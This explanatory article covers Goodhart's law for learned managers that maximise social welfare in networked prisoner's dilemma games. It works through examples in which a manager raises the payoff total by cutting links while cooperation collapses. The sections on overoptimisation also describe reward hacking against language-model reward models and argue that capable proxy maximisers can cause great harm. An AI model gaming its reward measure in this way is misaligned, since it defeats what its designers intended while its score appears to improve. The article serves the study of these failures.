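# Goodhart's law and learned managers that maximise social welfare in multi-agent systems

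## What is a learned manager, and what does it maximise?

A learned manager is a program that learns by trial and error how to steer a group of agents to raise a number that describes the whole group. The agents may be simulated players, people in an online game or AI systems acting on their own. The number is usually the sum or average of what the agents earn, which economists call social welfare. Many papers call the program a "social planner", a term from mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to choose rules that lead self-interested people to a good result.

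Economists have designed such rules by hand for decades, with mathematical guarantees where they could get them, but even small problems can be hard. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues point out in *Deep mechanism design* (2025) that an auction with two bidders and a bundle of two items remains only partly solved. A neural network that learns from simulated players can search for good rules without anyone solving the equations, but people may find it hard to work out why it settled on a rule. Most of this work is still proof of concept, and the researchers do not think their designs are ready for real tax systems or public health policy.

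### Agents, links and the prisoner's dilemma

In much of this research, the agents form a network, and two agents are neighbours if a link joins them. In each round, every agent plays a small game with each neighbour and adds up what it earned.

A common choice of game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, where defecting means taking the action that benefits oneself at the other's expense. Chen and Heydari (2024), in *Adaptive Network Intervention for Complex Systems*, who trained a manager to add and cut links, gave a player these payoffs:

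| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −0.5 | −4 |
| **Player defects** | 0 | −3 |

The payoffs are easiest to read as losses, with 0 the best a player can get. Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a higher payoff: 0 instead of −0.5 against a cooperator, and −3 instead of −4 against a defector. But if both defect, each gets −3, when they could have had −0.5 each by cooperating. The ordering 0 > −0.5 > −3 > −4 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and any other numbers in the same order would too. More generally, a social dilemma is any situation, such as overfishing, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

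Chen and Heydari's agents each start as a cooperator or a defector and behave the same way towards all their neighbours, without any such reasoning. They change type only by imitation. After each round, an agent has probability *p*, the imitation probability, of comparing its total for that round with one neighbour's. If the neighbour's total was higher, the agent copies the neighbour's type.

This simple rule is enough to spread defection. Take four agents, each linked to the other three, and apply the payoffs above:

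| Defectors in the group | Each cooperator's total | Each defector's total | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | – | −6 |
| 1 | −5 | 0 | −15 |
| 2 | −8.5 | −3 | −23 |
| 3 | −12 | −6 | −30 |
| 4 | – | −9 | −36 |

As long as the group contains both types, defectors score higher than cooperators. A cooperator that compares itself with a defector therefore always switches, and a defector never switches back. Each switch raises the switcher's own score, from −5 to −3 in the first case, but the group's average score gradually falls from −1.5 to −9.

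On a sparser network, cooperation can spread to defectors instead. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are neighbours with four links each, and that the cooperator's other three neighbours cooperate while the defector's other three defect. The cooperator's total is −4 − 1.5 = −5.5. The defector's is 0 − 9 = −9, so if it compares the two totals, it becomes a cooperator. Which behaviour spreads can thus depend on who is linked to whom, so a manager that controls links can influence the outcome.

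### How the manager learns

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train such a program. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the basic loop in *Embedded Agency*, in which an agent takes an action, its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the exchange repeats. The program's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it observes, and training adjusts the policy so that the program receives more reward over time.

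In deep Q-learning, the method that Chen and Heydari used, a neural network estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each available action. At first the estimates are worthless, so the program often acts at random. After each action, the algorithm moves that action's estimate towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the best next action. As the estimates improve, the program acts at random less often and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The designers' intentions affect this process only through the reward, so extra training won't make the program account for anything they care about that the reward leaves out.

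A learned manager's environment is the group of agents it manages. In each round, the manager observes the agents and perhaps the links between them. It then uses its lever, meaning whatever its designers allow it to change. The agents act, earn their payoffs and adapt, for instance by copying a neighbour. The manager then receives the welfare measure as its reward.

If the agents and the manager learn at a similar pace, the manager's policy is always fitted to the agents' earlier behaviour. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this to two pedestrians who collide because each steps aside in the same direction. They describe nested training loops as one remedy. In a fast inner loop, new agents adjust to a given policy, and a slow outer loop updates that policy using results from many batches of agents that have already adjusted to it.

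### The objective

Written out, a manager that maximises total payoffs looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ uᵢ(t) ]

Here uᵢ(t) is the payoff of agent i in round t, which in the network game is the total over all its neighbours. The inner sum, Σᵢ, adds up the payoffs of all N agents in that round, and the outer sum, Σₜ, adds up these totals from round 0 to the last round, T. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rounds count for less. With γ = 0.9, a payoff ten rounds away counts for about 35% of the same payoff now. With γ = 0.5 it counts for about 0.1%, so a manager with that setting has almost no reason to accept a loss now to make the group more cooperative later. E is the expected value, the average over everything that chance decides, such as which agents start as defectors and which neighbour an agent looks at.

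The formula contains only payoffs. It has no term for how many agents cooperate, how many links they have left or which agents earned the payoffs. These factors can affect the result only by changing the total payoff.

### What the manager can change

Levers differ a great deal from one study to the next, and so does the power that comes with them. They fall into roughly five kinds:

- Links. Shirado and Christakis (2020) used a program with a fixed policy, so not a learned one, to advise people to drop uncooperative partners, and cooperation in the groups rose.
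- Information. In repeated auctions where the winner pays its own bid, bidders can drift into collusion. Tacchetti and colleagues cite simulations in which revealing the lowest bid that would have won made the bidding more competitive.
- Shares of a resource. The planner in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) divides up local pools of a resource among agents on a network.
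- Payments. One planner learned to reward players for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Once cooperation had spread and the rewards had become expensive, it switched to penalising defection.
- Rules. If the highest bidder wins an auction but pays only the second-highest bid, a rational bidder has no reason to misstate what the item is worth to it. Economists found that rule by hand, but neural networks have since learned auction rules of their own.

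Payments can change what an agent does, but they add nothing to total welfare themselves. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models a principal, such as an insurer, and an agent, such as its client. The principal attaches a payment to each action open to the agent. When the agent acts, it receives its own reward plus the payment, and the principal receives its own reward minus the payment. The state of the world also changes, which affects what both can earn next. The payment cancels out when the two sides are added together, so it changes total welfare only if it leads the agent to choose a different action.

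Cutting a link, by contrast, removes an interaction and any payoffs, good or bad, that the two agents would have got from it.

### Ways of adding up payoffs

A learned manager needs a single number to maximise, but each agent in a group has its own payoff. A social welfare function combines these payoffs into one score for each possible state of the group, so that states can be compared. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, write it as a weighted average of individual payoffs, with weights that the planner has to choose. Equal weights give utilitarian welfare, the plain sum or mean. Rosenfeld and Xu stress that even equal weights, which look neutral, are a value judgement, because they settle how much one agent's gain may make up for another's loss.

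Another option is the worst-off measure, or "max-min", which scores a state by the payoff of the agent who has least. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, regardless of the total payoff. It is the average gap between the payoffs of every possible pair of agents (counting each pair in both orders, and each agent paired with itself), divided by twice the mean payoff. It is 0 if everyone has the same payoff and approaches 1 in a large group where one agent has everything, though with four agents it cannot exceed 0.75.

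Consider two outcomes for the same four agents, this time with positive payoffs:

| | Payoffs | Sum | Mean | Worst-off | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome A** | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 0.1 |
| **Outcome B** | 1, 2, 5, 16 | 24 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

A manager that maximises the sum or the mean would steer the group to B. One that maximises the worst-off agent's payoff or minimises the Gini coefficient would steer it to A. Weights can also change which outcome scores higher. If the first two agents count double, A scores 28 and B scores 27.

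Some designers combine measures. The AI Economist, a planner that learned to set taxes in a simulated economy, maximised total income multiplied by a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient. If equality is one minus the coefficient, A scores 18 and B scores 12, so this manager would also choose A.

The sum and the mean always rank outcomes the same way when the number of agents is fixed, but they can rank them differently if a manager may expel someone. Removing the poorest agent from outcome B raises the mean from 6 to about 7.7, although nobody has gained anything and the sum has dropped to 23. The Gini coefficient assumes that payoffs are not negative, so it isn't meaningful for the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above. Adding a large enough constant to every payoff would make them positive, but the coefficient would then depend on the constant, which is arbitrary.

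### Goodhart's law, and the difference between a goal and a measure

Long before learned managers, people worried that a measure could become unreliable once someone used it to guide decisions. The best-known form of this worry comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, because the two had seemed to move together. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that Goodhart and Andrew Crockett had found quite a stable relationship in 1970. By 1975, many such relationships had broken down.

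Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog repost of a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. According to the same account, the breakdowns were worst for the quantities that central banks had picked as targets. The oil shock and other upheavals of those years could explain a general weakening of statistical relationships, but they less easily explain why the targeted quantities were affected most.

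Most people now know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published this wording in 1997 in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart's Law* that she was writing about examination results. Her version differs slightly from Goodhart's, which describes the collapse of a relationship between two quantities, because she doesn't mention the second quantity. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is closely related. It holds that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more it invites corruption and distorts what it was supposed to monitor.

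Goodhart's wording is more useful here because it includes the second quantity. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives each quantity its own symbol. The goal G scores every state of the system by what the person in charge really wants, while the measure M, or proxy, scores every state by what that person can observe and act on. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising M destroys the statistical relationship between M and G, which can happen in at least four ways.

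For a learned manager, M is the welfare measure in the reward, and G is what the designers hoped to get by raising it, which might be a group that cooperates, stays in contact and leaves nobody out. If the designers want only the largest possible total payoff and use that total as M, then M and G are the same, and Goodhart's law does not apply as long as the payoffs record what the agents really gain. But most people who set out to promote cooperation want more than the largest total.

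In the group of four linked agents, the total can look like a safe stand-in for cooperation because each additional defector lowers it, from −6 with no defectors through −15, −23 and −30 to −36 with four. An observer of that group would find that the total tracked the number of cooperators perfectly, which is an observed regularity in Goodhart's sense. It held while all six links stayed in place, but a manager that can cut links may remove some of them.

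## How does pressure on a measure break its link with the goal?

Total payoff can stop tracking cooperation because the manager cuts links, because a trial run was lucky, or because the network is denser than any its designers have seen. Manheim and Garrabrant sort such failures into four types by mechanism: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They model optimisation as ruling out every state in which the measure M falls below a threshold c, where a higher c means more pressure. The types often occur together.

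### Regressional: high scores are partly luck

Suppose a manager can wire up a group in 100 ways and tries each one for a few rounds. The goal G is the average payoff a wiring would give in the long run, and the measure M is its average payoff in the trial. M = G + ξ, where ξ is noise from chance events, such as which agents started as defectors. The wiring with the highest M is probably better than most, but it probably also had a lucky trial, so on average its long-run payoff will be lower than its trial payoff.

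If G and ξ are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected goal for a wiring that scored m is

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[G] − E[ξ]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Var is variance, a measure of how widely a quantity spreads around its average. The fraction at the end is the share of the apparent gain that is real, and it equals one half when G and ξ have the same variance. In that case, if the wirings are worth 50 points on average and the noise averages zero, a wiring that scored 70 is worth 60 on average, because half of its 20-point lead was noise.

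Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision here, since the expected goal rises whenever the measure does, but a better measure would make the choice more reliable. If G and ξ both have a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 wirings will score about 85 on average and be worth about 68. Running each trial four times and averaging the results cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, which raises the goal's share of the variance in scores to 80%. The winner then scores lower, at about 78, but is worth more, at about 72.

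Manheim and Garrabrant regard this type as the most basic, because no inexact measure can avoid it. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian estimate, which pulls each score towards typical values, removes the predictable disappointment. If the scores are equally noisy and normally distributed, this correction leaves their ranking unchanged, but with other kinds of noise it can change the ranking. In their example, the true values have a variance of 1 and the measure is always off by exactly 10, with equal chances of being too high or too low. A reading of 11.2 then almost certainly comes from a true value of 1.2, and a reading of −8.5 from a true value of 1.5, so the option with the much lower reading is better. Making this correction requires knowing how the noise is distributed.

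### Extremal: leaving the range in which the relation held

Designers learn how a measure relates to a goal from the states they have seen, but optimisation can push the system into states nobody has seen. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can go wrong. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the measure is a simplification that works well enough within the observed range.

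In an invented example, a group's cooperation rate is 0.2k − 0.02k², where k is the number of links per agent. The designers have only seen groups with one to three links per agent, so they approximate the curve with its tangent at k = 2. They then train a manager to raise the cooperation rate that the tangent predicts.

| Links per agent | Real cooperation rate | Rate predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|
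| 1 | 18% | 20% |
| 2 | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 42% | 44% |
| 5 | 50% | 68% |
| 7 | 42% | 92% |

In the observed range, the line is never off by more than two percentage points. But it never turns down, so the manager keeps adding links. Real cooperation peaks at five links per agent and by seven has fallen back to its level at three.

Simulations have found peaks of this kind. In *Making new connections towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2008), a player gained a link whenever its strategy spread to another player, up to a fixed maximum. Cooperation did best when that maximum was between about 50 and 70 links. *Evolution of interactions and cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2011) reports a similar optimum for the number of new links per step, and this optimum depended on how much players could gain by defecting. If players acquire too many links, the network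 starts to resemble one in which anyone can interact with anyone, and cooperators lose the protection of cooperative neighbours.

Agents that learn from their own rewards instead of imitating others also defect more in dense networks. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, gave each of 32 agents its own neural network and let it play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. In random networks where each pair had more than a 20% chance of a link (about six neighbours per agent), most runs ended with everyone defecting. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, both players defected in fewer than 60% of games when agents were on average more than three steps apart, but often in more than 80% when they were less than 2.5 steps apart.

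Removing links cannot increase cooperation indefinitely, because an agent with no neighbours has nobody to cooperate with. Someone who saw only these results might miss this limit and train a manager to keep removing links. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a change of regime. The relation between measure and goal changes past some boundary, so even a perfect description of the observed range does not help predict what happens beyond it.

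Extremal failures are dangerous, according to Demski and Garrabrant, because they can come with little or no warning. A weak optimiser stays in the familiar range, where the measure works, so a test of a half-trained manager may show nothing wrong.

### Causal: copying the symptom of cooperation

In many groups the best-connected agents are also the most cooperative. One possible reason is that agents drop links to defectors and keep links to cooperators, so cooperators end up with more links. Links and cooperation would then go together even if the links didn't make anyone cooperate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Different Reactions to Adverse Neighborhoods in Games of Cooperation*, simulated players who respond to uncooperative neighbours either by rewiring some of their links or by moving elsewhere, and found that rewiring generally promoted cooperation more than moving did.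 The question of whether links cause cooperation also arises with people. *Strong links promote the emergence of cooperative elites* lists settings with both strong ties and high cooperation, such as the diamond trade and hunter-gatherer societies, and asks whether the ties are a cause.

Someone who only wants to find a cooperative group can largely ignore this doubt, because among many groups that formed on their own, those with the most links are likely to be cooperative. The doubt matters much more for a manager that adds the links itself.

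In the earlier example of a sparser network, a cooperator scored −5.5 and the defector next to it scored −9, so cooperation could spread to the defector. Suppose the manager now links the cooperator to one of the defector's defecting neighbours. With Chen and Heydari's payoffs, this lowers the cooperator's score by 4 points to −9.5, while the defector's stays at −9. If the cooperator then compares itself with the defector, it will start to defect. The manager has raised the number of links and reversed the direction in which behaviour spreads between these two agents.

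*The prisoners dilemma on a stochastic non-growth network evolution model* (2007) suggests a limit on how many links a group can have before cooperation fails. It models a population in which each newcomer links to its parent and to some random others. Cooperation prevails as long as the average number of links is at most b/c, where c is what a cooperator gives up to help and b is what the other player gains. Random links dilute the advantage cooperators get from being linked to a cooperating parent. With b/c = 5, a manager could safely go up to an average of five links per agent. Son and colleagues also set b/c to 5, and their random networks shifted to defection at about six links per agent. But their agents learn and have no parents, so the close match may be a coincidence.

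Manheim and Garrabrant describe three points at which an intervention can break a correlation. Each has a counterpart in a network:

- The manager changes the measure directly, for example by adding links, as above. A teacher who alters test scores does the same thing.
- The manager changes something between goal and measure. If cooperating earns an agent a good reputation, and a good reputation attracts links, a manager could give everyone a good reputation. Links would increase, but they would no longer reveal who cooperates.
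- The manager changes a shared cause. Perhaps agents that stay in the group for longer both cooperate more and collect more links. Making everyone stay could then raise both, which is a real improvement. But once all agents stay equally long, the remaining differences in their links are a poor guide to cooperation, and pushing the link count further may do no good.

A causal failure can occur without extreme values. In the example, adding a single link left the network well within its usual density. It can also occur when the original correlation was correctly understood, because the intervention itself can change that correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a wind farm, where building many windmills in a windy place slows the wind.

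### Adversarial: agents with goals of their own

In the adversarial type, someone with a different goal exploits the measure. In the usual example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the payment. Agents that find out what a manager rewards could exploit that measure in a similar way. Chen and Heydari's agents cannot, because they respond only to their own and their neighbours' payoffs.

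Demski and Garrabrant expect the types to appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Dealing with one type therefore does not prevent the others. For a manager that rewires a network, the causal type could appear very early, because the manager acts only by intervening.

### When too much optimisation is useless, and when it is harmful

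Normally distributed, independent noise slows progress towards the goal but never reverses it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues gave a well-known demonstration of a reversal in language models. They studied reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use their scores as a measure when training chatbots. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised GPT-3-type language models against the smaller ones. The measured score kept rising, while the reference score rose, peaked and fell. When they optimised by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest measured score, the reference score followed the curve R = d(α − βd), where d grows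 as the optimised model moves away from the original, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all of the gain is gone. The curve was fitted to values of n up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better reference scores. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, because the answers had become unlike those used to train the smaller reward models.

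The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains failures in current models in much the same way. Theorists have tried to work out when to expect a reversal.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also start from M = G + ξ, but let G and ξ follow distributions other than the normal. They call ξ the discrepancy, because it need not be random noise. They keep only the candidates with the highest M, progressively shrink that group, and check whether M and G still rise together within it. They call Goodhart's law weak if pushing M higher stops helping G, and strong if it harms G.

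The outcome depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly large values become rare. In a normal distribution they become rare extremely fast, and a value ten standard deviations above the average practically never occurs. In a power-law distribution, doubling a large value divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor each time, perhaps six, so enormous values do turn up now and then. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main results, all for a discrepancy that is independent of the goal, are these:

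| Goal | Discrepancy | As the measure goes up and up |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, but M and G become ever less correlated among the top candidates |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then stays flat |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its original average |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail than the goal's | M becomes an almost perfect guide to G |
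| Power law | Power law, thicker tail than the goal's | Among the top candidates, a higher M goes with a lower G |

Selecting for high scores can make a measure and its goal negatively related among the selected candidates, even when the discrepancy between them is unrelated to the goal. For example, the measure M might be a goal G between 0 and 1 plus a power-law discrepancy whose density falls with the fourth power of its size, with a selection threshold of M = 10. A worthless candidate (G = 0) then needs a discrepancy of at least 10 to pass, and an excellent one (G = 1) needs at least 9. Discrepancies above a large value exceed it by half that value on average, so the worthless candidates that pass score 15 on average and the excellent ones 14.5. Within the selected group, a higher score is therefore weak evidence of a lower G. If the discrepancy is exponential instead, the average excess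 is the same for all candidates, and the score carries no information about G within that group.

In this example, the goal loses the gains from earlier optimisation and falls back to the average of an unselected candidate, but no lower. If both the goal and the discrepancy follow power laws, this reversal can come very late. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed, it began only when they kept about one candidate in four million.

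A high initial correlation between the measure M and the goal G does not always make strong selection safe. When the discrepancy between them is heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, keeping at least the top 49% of candidates if the correlation is 0.9 and at least the top 14% if it is 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. When the discrepancy is normally distributed, selection can go much further, and their formula for that case allows selection down to about one candidate in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99.

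Even that may not be enough for a network manager. Ten agents have 45 possible links between them and can form 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, different networks. A manager that found the best-scoring one would have selected harder than either rule allows. Real managers exert less pressure because they change a few links at a time and examine only a small part of these possibilities, but nobody has worked out how much less.

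### If the discrepancy depends on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. They also define the outcomes by what happens to the goal as M goes to its limit:

- No Goodhart: M stays informative, and the goal reaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation between M and G among the top candidates fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
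- Weak: the goal remains stuck below its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

The newer definition of "strong" therefore requires a worse outcome than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's 2024 definition. A case where the goal rises and then returns to its original average, as in the power-law example, is strong under the 2024 definition but weak under the newer one.

Majka and El-Mhamdi work through two cases. In the first, goal and discrepancy are both normal and may be correlated, and the goal has the larger variance. For a high threshold m, with both averages at zero, the expected goal is approximately

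E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2 Cov(G, ξ))

Cov, the covariance, is positive if G and ξ tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. With zero covariance, the fraction is the same as in the regressional formula. Suppose the goal's variance is 2 and the discrepancy's is 1. The goal's share of a high score is two thirds with zero covariance, 60% with a covariance of 1, and 75% with a covariance of −0.5. Dependence changes how fast the goal rises but doesn't stop it from rising, so Goodhart's law stays benign.

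In the second case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, the discrepancy has a power-law tail, and large discrepancies occur mostly where the goal is small. Selecting for a high M then amounts to selecting for a large discrepancy, and therefore for a goal near zero, its minimum. A thinner tail makes this worse, whereas thick tails were the danger when the discrepancy was independent of the goal. If the discrepancy's density falls with the third power of its size, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter, and with the fourth power, to an eighth. Estimating the harm therefore requires knowing where large discrepancies occur as well as the shape of the discrepancy's distribution.

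El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found an even more extreme example, in which the discrepancy averages zero at every level of the goal but has a thicker tail at lower levels. Maximising M can then drive the expected value of the goal down without limit.

### Which assumptions a managed group violates

None of these theorems was written with a managed network in mind, and such a network breaks several of their assumptions.

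The independence assumption fails first, because cutting a link both changes the total payoff and removes an opportunity to cooperate, so the same action moves both the measure and the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow for dependence, but only in two specific forms, and there is no evidence that a managed group follows either. The worry is that the manager gains most on the measure exactly where the group loses most, as in their second case.

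The theorems also assume a fixed pool of candidates whose scores don't depend on what the optimiser does. But agents in a managed group respond to the manager. A new link changes who copies whom, which changes who cooperates in the next round and therefore what every other possible link would achieve. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe training in such a setting as a search across a landscape that shifts as the search proceeds. They leave this effect out of their own argument because they consider the research on it too preliminary.

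In a toy simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has shown before. The measure is the user's predicted satisfaction, but the prediction underestimates how fast tastes drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest score on the goal was 56,539. The version with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this suggestive but not compelling, and one simulation with hand-picked settings can't show how common such failures are. Still, a manager faces a similar risk if its designers train it on simulated agents that imitate one another less often than the real ones do.

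Another mismatch benefits the group. The theorems describe what happens as the measure grows without limit, or at least far into its tail, but a finite group with fixed payoffs has no such tail. With Chen and Heydari's payoffs, the total for four agents stays between −36 and 0 in every round. Results about infinitely bad outcomes therefore don't carry over literally, but the milder results might, since a goal can peak and decline within a limited range.

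Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the tail results hold only for particular families of distributions. They still think a strong Goodhart effect is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal and so calculate in advance where the measure will break down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related result, that a capable enough maximiser of a simple proxy does great harm, while a suitably constrained one can still be useful. The breakdown is easier to detect in a simulated group. If the designers want cooperation and contact, they can record the cooperation rate and the number of links throughout training, and stop training when these no longer rise with the total. In a group of people, they could still count links and choices, but it would be much harder to record what the members hoped to get out of the group.

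## Can a network of defectors score better than a network of cooperators?

A network of defectors can score better than a network of cooperators if the score is the plain sum of payoffs and the manager can cut links. In the hardest setting that Chen and Heydari tested, a manager trained to raise social welfare ended up with 20 defectors in a sparse, chain-like network. Under the paper's payoffs, that network has a higher total than a network of 20 cooperators who are all linked to one another. This comparison is calculated from the published payoffs and is not a finding of the paper, which does not make clear whether the manager maximised a plain sum.

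### A manager that changes one link at a time

Chen and Heydari let their manager add or cut only one link per round, and it could not break the network into separate pieces. They tested it on groups of 10 and 20 agents. Each agent was randomly assigned to start as a cooperator or a defector, and each pair of agents had a 50% chance of starting with a link, so a group of 20 began with about 95 of its 190 possible links. Games lasted 50 rounds in the small groups and 100 in the large ones. The imitation probability was 0 (agents never changed type), 0.5 or 1.

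Even with one change per round, picking the right link is hard to learn. A standard deep Q-learning manager has to estimate a value for every pair of agents, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. Chen and Heydari therefore split the decision into two steps, each with its own neural network. The first step picks an agent, and the second picks another to link to it or unlink from it. With 20 agents, the manager chooses among 20 agents and then among the other 19, instead of among 190 pairs. The idea builds on *Efficient Network Structures with Separable Heterogeneous Connection Costs* (Heydari, Mosleh and Dalili, 2015), which splits the cost of each link into one share for each end.

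The first step uses a graph neural network to describe each agent by combining its own features with those of its neighbours. The network does this twice, so the description also reflects the neighbours' neighbours. The second step uses the chosen agent's current links and a summary of its neighbours. Chen and Heydari trained the second step on randomly chosen agents, then froze it and trained the first step. Training ran for 10,000 games.

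They compared this two-step manager with a "flat" manager of similar size, which used ordinary deep Q-learning to choose links directly, and with a manager that acted at random. Across 1,000 test games per setting, the two-step manager achieved the highest welfare in every setting, both on average over the game and at the end. The flat manager did slightly better than chance with 10 agents and about as well as chance with 20. All three did worse as the imitation probability rose. Only the two-step manager had higher welfare at the end of the game than its average over the game.

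For the groups of 20, Chen and Heydari also looked at what the two-step manager did to the network:

| Imitation probability | What the agents did | What the manager did | Final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kept their types | Linked cooperators to one another and cut most other links | A dense core of cooperators with loosely attached defectors |
| 0.5 | 3 of 13 cooperators defected by mid-game, and 10 were left at the end | Mainly cut links between cooperators and defectors | A robust community of cooperators with some links to defectors |
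| 1 | All cooperators defected by mid-game | Cut links between defectors | A sparse chain of defectors with few branches |

These descriptions come from one randomly chosen example, but the averages show the same pattern. In every setting, agents lost links over time, and they lost more when imitation was more frequent. At an imitation probability of 1, agents ended with two links each on average, and the network's diameter (the number of steps between the two agents furthest apart) was 8. Chen and Heydari call this outcome a collapse and attribute it to the manager's limited authority.

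### Counting the links

With these payoffs, a network's total depends only on how many links it has of each kind. A link between two cooperators contributes −1 per round (−0.5 for each), a link between a cooperator and a defector −4, and a link between two defectors −6. Some totals for 20 agents are:

| Network | Links | Total | Per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, ten of each type | 95 | −357.5 | −17.9 |
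| The same links, all defectors | 95 | −570 | −28.5 |
| Chain-like network, all defectors | 20 | −120 | −6 |
| Complete network, all cooperators | 190 | −190 | −9.5 |
| Sparse network, all cooperators | 20 | −20 | −1 |

The first row is an average. Ten cooperators and ten defectors form 45 pairs of cooperators, 45 pairs of defectors and 100 mixed pairs, and about half the pairs of each kind have a link. The chain has 20 links because each link counts towards the average for both agents it connects.

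Going from the random start to the chain raises the total by 237.5 points, while the cooperation rate drops from 50% to zero. The spread of defection alone would have lowered the total by 212.5 points, to −570, but cutting 75 links adds 450 points, more than twice that loss.

The result also holds with fewer defectors at the start. A random start with 19 cooperators and one defector scores about −123.5, still slightly worse than the chain in which everyone defects. Only a start with no defectors, at about −95, would beat that chain.

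The chain of defectors also scores higher than the complete network of cooperators under the plain sum, at −120 against −190. A link between defectors lowers the sum six times as much as a link between cooperators, so a network of defectors scores higher whenever the cooperators have more than six times as many links. With 20 agents and a chain of 20 links, this happens when the cooperators average more than 12 links each.

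This reversal cannot happen in small groups. A connected network of n agents has between n − 1 and n(n − 1)/2 links. The maximum is n/2 times the minimum, so one network can have more than six times as many links as another only if the group has more than 12 agents. In a group of 10, the sparsest network of defectors scores −54, which is worse than the −45 of the complete network of cooperators. A designer who compared these extremes only in small groups would miss the reversal.

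The total ranks two networks correctly if they have the same number of links. For example, twenty links score −20 among cooperators and −120 among defectors. All six links stayed in place in the group of four, so the total looked like a safe stand-in for cooperation there. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the failure is causal, because cutting a link changes the total directly without making anyone cooperate.

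No payoff in this game is above zero, so the highest possible total is 0, which a network reaches by having no links. Only the rule against disconnected networks keeps a manager from aiming for this. Under that rule, 20 agents need at least 19 links, so the best score for a group of defectors is −114. The network Chen and Heydari report is within about one link of that score.

### Adding 4 to every payoff

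Suppose every payoff were 4 points higher:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3.5 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 4 | 1 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, since 4 > 3.5 > 1 > 0. A player still gains 0.5 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. But a link now contributes 7 if it joins two cooperators, 4 if it joins a cooperator and a defector, and 2 if it joins two defectors.

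The sum is now misleading in the opposite way. A manager can raise it by adding any link, whichever two agents the link connects, whereas with the original payoffs it could do so by cutting any link. A complete network of 20 defectors now scores 190 × 2 = 380, while 20 cooperators with 20 links score only 140.

Adding a constant *a* to every payoff adds 2*a* to the total for each link. If the number of links is fixed, all totals change by the same amount, so their order stays the same, which is why game theorists usually treat such a constant as harmless. If the manager controls the number of links, the constant acts as a bonus for each link, or a penalty if negative.

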